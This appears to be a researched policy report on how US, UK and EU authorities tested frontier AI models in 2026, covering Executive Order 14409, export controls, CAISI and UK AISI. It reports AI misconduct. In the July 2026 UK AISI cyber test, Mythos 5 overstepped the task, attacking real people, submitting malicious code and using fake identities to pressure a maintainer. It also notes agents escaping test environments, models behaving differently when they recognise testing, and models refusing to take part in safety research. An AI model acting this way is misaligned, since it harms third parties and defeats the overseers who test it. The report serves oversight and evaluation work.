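Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a similar order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Earlier drafts asked companies for 90 days of early access to their models, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a maximum of 30 days.

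The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science and technology adviser. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

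Companies can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together.

Several news reports described the order's access period as the 30 days before public release, but under the text it ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks earlier. Banks and technology companies had Claude Mythos Preview in April while the Treasury was still asking for it. Under the order, the Treasury would have had access first. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government its model for one afternoon would also be taking part.

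The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Officials would have to learn about it through CAISI's agreements or a disclosure law.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Another section expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws.

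According to the Congressional Research Service, a dangerous model could go undetected under the order if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The agencies also got no new money for the work.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the rules for this process around the deadline and presented them at the White House on August 4 to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will give the details only to companies that take part, according to three unnamed sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the rest of the framework to be secret.

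Public knowledge of the government's review framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would jointly run the review.

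Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, since nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The exemption makes more sense in practice, because the open-weight models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to submit them. CAISI can also download these models on the day they come out. But an American company could release a dangerous open-weight model too, and the government would then start testing it at the same time as everyone else.

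Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets officials test what customers will get, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for weeks or months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants companies to disclose any system that reaches the benchmark's state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development.

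During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company's employees would have limited use of it. This would reduce the risk of theft or accident during those weeks. The company would also lose some use of its best research tool for up to a month, which gives it a reason to submit the model late or keep the review short.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 9. By August, members of Congress were asking about the halt, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. CAISI kept testing models, so the government still got the information, but outside researchers and state officials no longer did.

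| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and others | The threshold measures cyber capabilities only |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | The government has not named the participants |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
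| Who judges | CAISI, with help from the TRAINS agencies | The NSA director decides which models qualify; several agencies review them |
| Who learns the results | The developer and federal agencies; the public, in some cases, until June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |

### How voluntary the testing is

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The company had added safeguards meant to make some of its Mythos models' abilities safe for general use. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

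News reports at the time gave one likely reason, that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. Another may have been an NSA test. Chomsky writes in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, reported that Mythos 5 broke into almost all of the NSA's cyber systems within several hours during a controlled exercise. This secondhand account leaves out important details, such as how much help the model had and whether the systems' defenders were trying to stop it.

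CAISI seems to have had little say in the shutdown, the government's most forceful intervention so far. Its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the models' abilities, and his staff appear to have tested Mythos or Fable a few days beforehand. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. If Transformer is right, the government's best technical evidence had little effect on the decision.

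The controls also hurt the government's own testers. On June 5 Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned later in June that they would lose access to Mythos because of the restrictions on Anthropic. The agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. To learn what a model can do, an agency needs to keep using it, because people discover new abilities over time.

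Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A person familiar with the request attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability rather than a general change of policy.

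OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The government eventually approved a wider release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since before the shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it might have accepted the limit even without the shutdown. But when it received the request, the industry had just seen that a model officials disliked could be shut down.

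VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name them or say who had rejected them, so they could include the three from June or others that the public has never heard of. He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and he compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

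A company can legally refuse to submit a model for review, but it then risks an export control order after launch, when it already has paying customers. Such an order would cost it far more than a month's delay. For the few companies at the frontier, the review works somewhat like a license. But an ordinary license has published criteria and usually some way to appeal, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

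The evidence for this is still thin. The known cases involve two companies in a single month, and no company is publicly known to have refused a review. The administration was still building its process in June. The process may have become more predictable since, but outsiders can't check while the framework is secret.

### CAISI's new name and the SI Force

CAISI lost much of its independence in the autumn. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." On October 12 a news report said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination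 problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The center also had no permanent leader. In April, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, within days. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has been running both.

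Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Events in June give some support to both views. CAISI was independent enough to test carefully, but decision-makers were free to ignore the results. If its staff now work beside those decision-makers, their results may count for more, but outsiders will find it harder to know whether the results were changed.

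A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, now sits above the center. Trump announced it on October 4. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and his responsibilities include overseeing the NSA.

The SI Force began by telling companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their models (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models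 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also reports that new laws and rules did not come up at the first meeting. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but did not name a penalty.

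The SI Force also manages an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In early December, the six participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to deadlines for their commitments. By December 31, 2026, each is to hire an outside auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a schedule for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

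*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the FRONTIER Act, but these auditors have no government license to lose. The administration has not explained how it will check what the companies do. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not one of the six companies.

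An auditor inside a company could learn things that a 30-day test would miss, such as how staff use an unreleased model. But the published commitments don't require anyone to share the auditors' findings with the government.

### Whether the tests and rules should be secret

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If Mythos 5 did break into the NSA's systems, publishing a useful report of the test would help attackers, because it would list the weaknesses the model found. A secret benchmark is also harder to cheat on. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A company that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

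The NSA has the strongest claim to run such tests because, according to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies were taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

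The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the government should test models but objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outsider has the standing or information to notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't take money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

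An extra assessor would add time and cost to a review that lasts 30 days at most. The federation answers that the cost should be manageable because the centers already work under government contracts. Their independence is a harder problem, because they rely on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, for much of their work. They could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less likely to challenge the NSA over a policy it cared about.

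In his June letter, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that it should have a role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that American researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings, and that CAISI had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. His argument is persuasive for foreign open-weight models, since anyone can download and test them and hiding CAISI's results therefore protects very little.

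For American models, the best comparison may be the Associated Press story's example of car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results, and manufacturers improve their cars. But a detailed account of how a model attacked a network could help someone carry out an attack, whereas a crash-test score doesn't help anyone cause an accident. A possible compromise is to publish scores and describe the tests but leave out working attacks, as CAISI's earlier reports did. Congress can also oversee classified work, as Warner's account of the NSA test illustrates, although senators can rarely repeat what they hear in such briefings.

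Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework itself. Companies need to know which models it covers, how long a review takes, and how to become a trusted partner. None of that would help a hacker. In September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the letter as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House declined to comment to Axios on why it was keeping the framework private. One possible reason is that officials want to change the rules quickly as models improve, but they could publish each new version.

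Critics who normally disagree about regulation have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private that could be more burdensome than Biden's policies. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks a civilian agency should do the testing so that the public can question it.

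Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, which compete with all the others. Early access to a rival's best model is also valuable, and without public criteria nobody can tell whether the government chose a trusted partner because the partner protects something important or because it has good connections. The federation suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does, which would address much of this complaint without revealing anything about the benchmark.

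Developers of open-weight models are unsure whether the exemption helps them. They avoid the delay, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has examined, especially if people start to treat a review as a seal of approval. The government could let these developers submit models voluntarily. It would then have to decide what to do when an open-weight model fails, since the company could not fix the problem after release.

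## Testing by Britain and the European Union, and access among allies

UK AISI looks for the same dangers in American models as CAISI does and publishes more of what it finds, but no law requires companies to show it anything. The European Union has such a law, and since August 2, 2026, its officials have been able to demand access to a model and test it themselves. Most other governments lack both the testers and a law like this.

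### Britain's AI Security Institute

In mid-2026 UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. CAISI had $15 million, so the British budget would be a little under $90 million. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so companies let it test their models voluntarily, often before release. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch.

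UK AISI's lack of regulatory power probably helps it get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, says companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The AI Office could use anything it finds as evidence in a case against the company, whereas UK AISI can only pass on what it learns.

The institute also gets more access than a paying customer does. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

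Companies publish some of the results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British testers are more productive, but CAISI may have given the companies findings that they could not publish.

The institute's findings have a short route to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute's website lists it as part of the science department, but the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, now oversees it, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

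Even with this money and influence, the institute struggles to keep up with new models. According to Koopman, several of its staff had taken time off work with stress by September 2026.

### Tests of hacking and of sabotage

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking capabilities on July 23, four days before that deadline. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the results.

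One test measured how well models could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Another test was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

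The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a criminal could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

The joint report shows that the June halt on CAISI's publications was not complete, at least for a Chinese model that CAISI tested with an ally.

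Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organizations on protecting themselves from hacking and works with the institute, has used similar tests in its warnings. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it reported in March 2026 that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

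UK AISI also tests whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that this is harder to establish than whether the model can misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety work.

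This kind of test matters for unreleased models because companies first use those models in their own research. But a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem, since a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, to compare the new network with the older one. Each model had to find a protected piece of data. The testers left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the companies' hacking filters.

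Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

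The activity began on July 25, but the institute did not notice until the morning of July 28, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The alert came from a general network alarm, and nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs, a total of more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record, and began scanning about 40,000 older test records for similar behavior.

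The public learned of the incident on August 4, when UK AISI published an account of it that acknowledged the institute's own mistakes. The testers had not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even with the right instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the institute did not name the software project or the other five models it had tested.

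The institute's account does not include the date it told Anthropic. The company commented publicly on August 4, calling for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Five weeks later, the company wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it still planned to assess the records of the British test. It published the results on October 23 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and judged the model's behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

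The institute published its own follow-up the same day. In August it had not known whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in a simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

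Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. Officials knew what the model had done within days of the alarm, but they took almost three months to work out what this implied about it.

The incident also showed that the institute was relying, at least in part, on company summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, and such summaries can leave things out. Anthropic uses a smaller model to write them, and at one point the summary broke off with a refusal to help with deception and account theft, The Record reports.

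Mythos 5 was already available to selected organizations before the July test, which is a good argument for continuing to test models after release. The institute has since stopped giving models open internet access by default and is adding live monitoring. These changes make its tests safer but could make them less informative, because a real attacker would use the internet.

### The EU's power to test models itself

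The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or have independent experts do it. The office can do this to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

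RUSI contrasts the published legal basis in the AI Act with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. A company can read the Act to see what officials may demand, and can challenge those demands in court.

The law is less clear about how much access is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. If the AI Office could use a model only through the customer interface, with the safeguards on, UK AISI could learn more about that model even though it has no power to demand access.

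Anthropic and OpenAI may be among the first companies on which the Commission uses its powers. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report summarized by The Next Web. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

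Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did break into real organizations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

The Commission's case would be easier to make for models that were on sale when they broke out, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. The lawyers' argument is stronger for unreleased models. If they are right, the AI Office could test a model on the day it went on sale but would have little power to investigate what the model had done in the company's tests a month earlier.

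### Washington's request to test first

British access to American models depends on the US government as well as on the companies. RUSI points out that the June export order against Anthropic applied to allies too. UK AISI was nevertheless using Mythos 5 by July 25. That month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

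In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official quoted in Koopman's September 25 report for City AM said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

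Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said it was initially giving access only to US organizations and was working with the government to add international partners. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Either officials applied the policy unevenly, or they allowed British tests once the American ones were finished.

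On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the restriction after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither account mentions whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1. If the *Telegraph* is right, UK AISI can again test American models before release, but Washington could withdraw its permission at any time.

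The US government has a reasonable case for getting access before its allies. If a model can break into American government networks, officials will want to fix those networks before anyone else has the model, and every organization with access increases the risk of a leak. This risk is smaller if the British test the model on the company's servers and never hold the weights.

If American officials tested a model first, took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and the company then released it immediately, British testers would have no time before release to find what the Americans had missed. Testing at the same time would avoid this problem.

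### What other governments can find out

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states". The two producers control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Few other countries can learn about dangerous capabilities by building their own frontier models.

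Allied governments can read system cards and UK AISI's reports, and they can test released models as paying customers, usually with the safeguards on. Their access to the most dangerous models is much less certain. In May 2026 European governments were trying to get models like Mythos for their own security testing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). RUSI notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The export order followed ten days later, and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning.

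Open-weight models are the main exception, because any government can keep a copy and test it. These tests also show roughly what criminals can do with the same model, but they reveal little about the best closed models, which were still well ahead of Kimi K3 in July.

Some countries are trying to reduce their dependence. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI, and Singapore's national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of countries will be able to train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that countries concentrate on controlling how they run and use models, negotiate guarantees of access, and pool resources with neighbors.

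A guarantee of access would need to come from the US government, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden the June export order. RUSI wants shared standards for deciding who gets access, with published criteria and a way for those left out to appeal. This would make access more predictable, but an American president could still suspend it for national security reasons. Several small countries could share scarce testers through a joint body, although companies might hesitate to trust one that answers to many governments.

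Britain plans to seek common international safety standards when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Trump administration has preferred to let AI companies largely police themselves, as Butcher notes, so an agreement that binds American developers looks unlikely for now.

A country can also collect evidence from organizations on its own territory. Narayan planned to amend a British cybersecurity bill to tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related breaches. American officials could not block those reports, but the British government would receive them only after an attack.

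## Security clearances, secondments and evaluators inside companies

Officials who rely on reports and test scores learn only what someone thought to write down or measure. The people who built the model know more, including which results surprised them and which tests they don't trust. Governments can learn from them by giving company staff security clearances to discuss classified information, hiring them, or placing evaluators in the company's offices.

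### What a clearance involves

An engineer at an AI company can get an American security clearance only if a government agency or a contractor with classified work sponsors the application. The company also needs its own facility clearance. Officials look at who owns the company, and foreign investors with real influence can delay approval or force changes in how the company governs itself.

The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record, much of it covering the past ten years. Investigators check the answers and, for a Top Secret clearance, usually interview the applicant and people who know them. An agency weighs the results against 13 guidelines. Having a parent in China leads to harder questions but doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Cannabis use counts against applicants even in California,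 where state law allows it.

In 2024 the Defense Department's vetting agency took about eight months on average to process a new Top Secret clearance and four to five months for a Secret one. At that pace, an engineer who applied when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have received a Top Secret clearance in December, after the company had moved on to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1. Agencies can grant interim clearances sooner, but these don't give access to all classified material.

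Only US citizens are eligible for a US security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to information up to the Secret level, but not to Restricted Data. Britain's usual check for regular work with secret material does not require British citizenship, but applicants normally need to have lived in the country for about five years.

A clearance also restricts what its holder can tell colleagues. If a cleared employee learns that a model has worked out something secret about weapons, they can't explain the problem to the uncleared engineers who would have to fix it. The NSA's proposed clearances for cryptography work could divide research teams in the same way.

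### How Anthropic and the NNSA tested for nuclear knowledge

Only a cleared government specialist can judge a model's answer to a question about nuclear bomb design. A correct answer is probably Restricted Data, so company staff also need clearances to discuss it. Even a list of the questions the model got wrong could reveal secrets, because a reader could work out which answers were right. If nobody at the company has a clearance, the government can say that a model is dangerous but can't fully explain why.

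The NNSA and Anthropic found a partial solution. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what nuclear information they could extract. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic has not disclosed the level.

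Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. The company wrote test prompts using examples from the NNSA and ran them through the classifier. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic then improved it and repeated the process. Because the prompts were invented, NNSA staff could judge the results without seeing users' conversations or showing Anthropic the classified information behind their judgments. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

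The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. About 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful, because the classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8 percent of the whole test. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of those 80.

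This matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 are dangerous. A classifier with the same detection rate would catch nine or ten of them, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would also produce about 100 false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's real traffic. For example, it flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which analyzes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, and a careful attacker would try to sound harmless.

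The classifier identifies what users are asking about but doesn't measure how much the model can help them. The government should have learned more about that from the NNSA's year of testing, but Anthropic's account of the partnership does not include the results. The company planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The method should be easiest to copy for nuclear weapons, because a single agency has most of the relevant secrets and can decide what to share. Knowledge about pathogens and software flaws is spread across many more organizations.

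### Foreign researchers at AI companies

Many of the people who know most about frontier models can't get an American clearance because they are not citizens. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of their researchers are Chinese nationals whom nobody has vetted. It attributes the first figure to its own research but gives no data for either.

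The best available check is MacroPolo's study of leading AI researchers. In 2022, about 37 percent of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and about 38 percent in China. This makes the institute's first figure plausible, but the study included universities as well as companies, and it recorded where people had studied, not their citizenship. Some who studied abroad have since become American citizens. The second figure looks too high, since it exceeds the Chinese share in MacroPolo's data even if none of those researchers has changed citizenship. The companies don't publish the citizenship of their research staff, so outsiders can't confirm either figure.

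Espionage by company staff is a real risk. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. But one conviction is very weak evidence of how common such thefts are, and a ban on foreign staff would remove many of the people who could explain a model to the government.

Officials came close to trying such a ban in June, when the Commerce Department's export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so the order affected fewer people than a clearance requirement would. According to the America First Policy Institute, the department let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. The institute points out that the order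 named only those two models. A foreign researcher barred from Mythos 5 might therefore still have been allowed to work on its more powerful successor.

### What NSPM-11 asks of agencies and companies

On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced President Biden's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI from theft. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing models together, securing data centers, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

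That last phrase could help with the problem of foreign staff. A company can interview an applicant and check references, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. Government help with vetting would not give anyone a clearance, though. The published memorandum does not mention clearances for company staff, but its classified annex may.

Officials could learn a lot from joint testing because they would work alongside people who know the model well. But NSPM-11 does not require any company to take part or to tell the government what its models can do. Its firmest demands apply to companies that sell to national security agencies. Contracts or other arrangements must ensure that a supplier cannot disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

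As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's models, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many people saw this rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic.

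### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. By April, a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked these actions, while an appeals court in Washington had let the Pentagon keep a designation under a separate law.

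The dispute put Anthropic's working relationship with the government at risk. The company had been supplying versions of Claude for classified government work since at least 2025. Cleared company engineers who support such systems are usually in regular contact with intelligence analysts, who may discover abilities that the company's tests missed.

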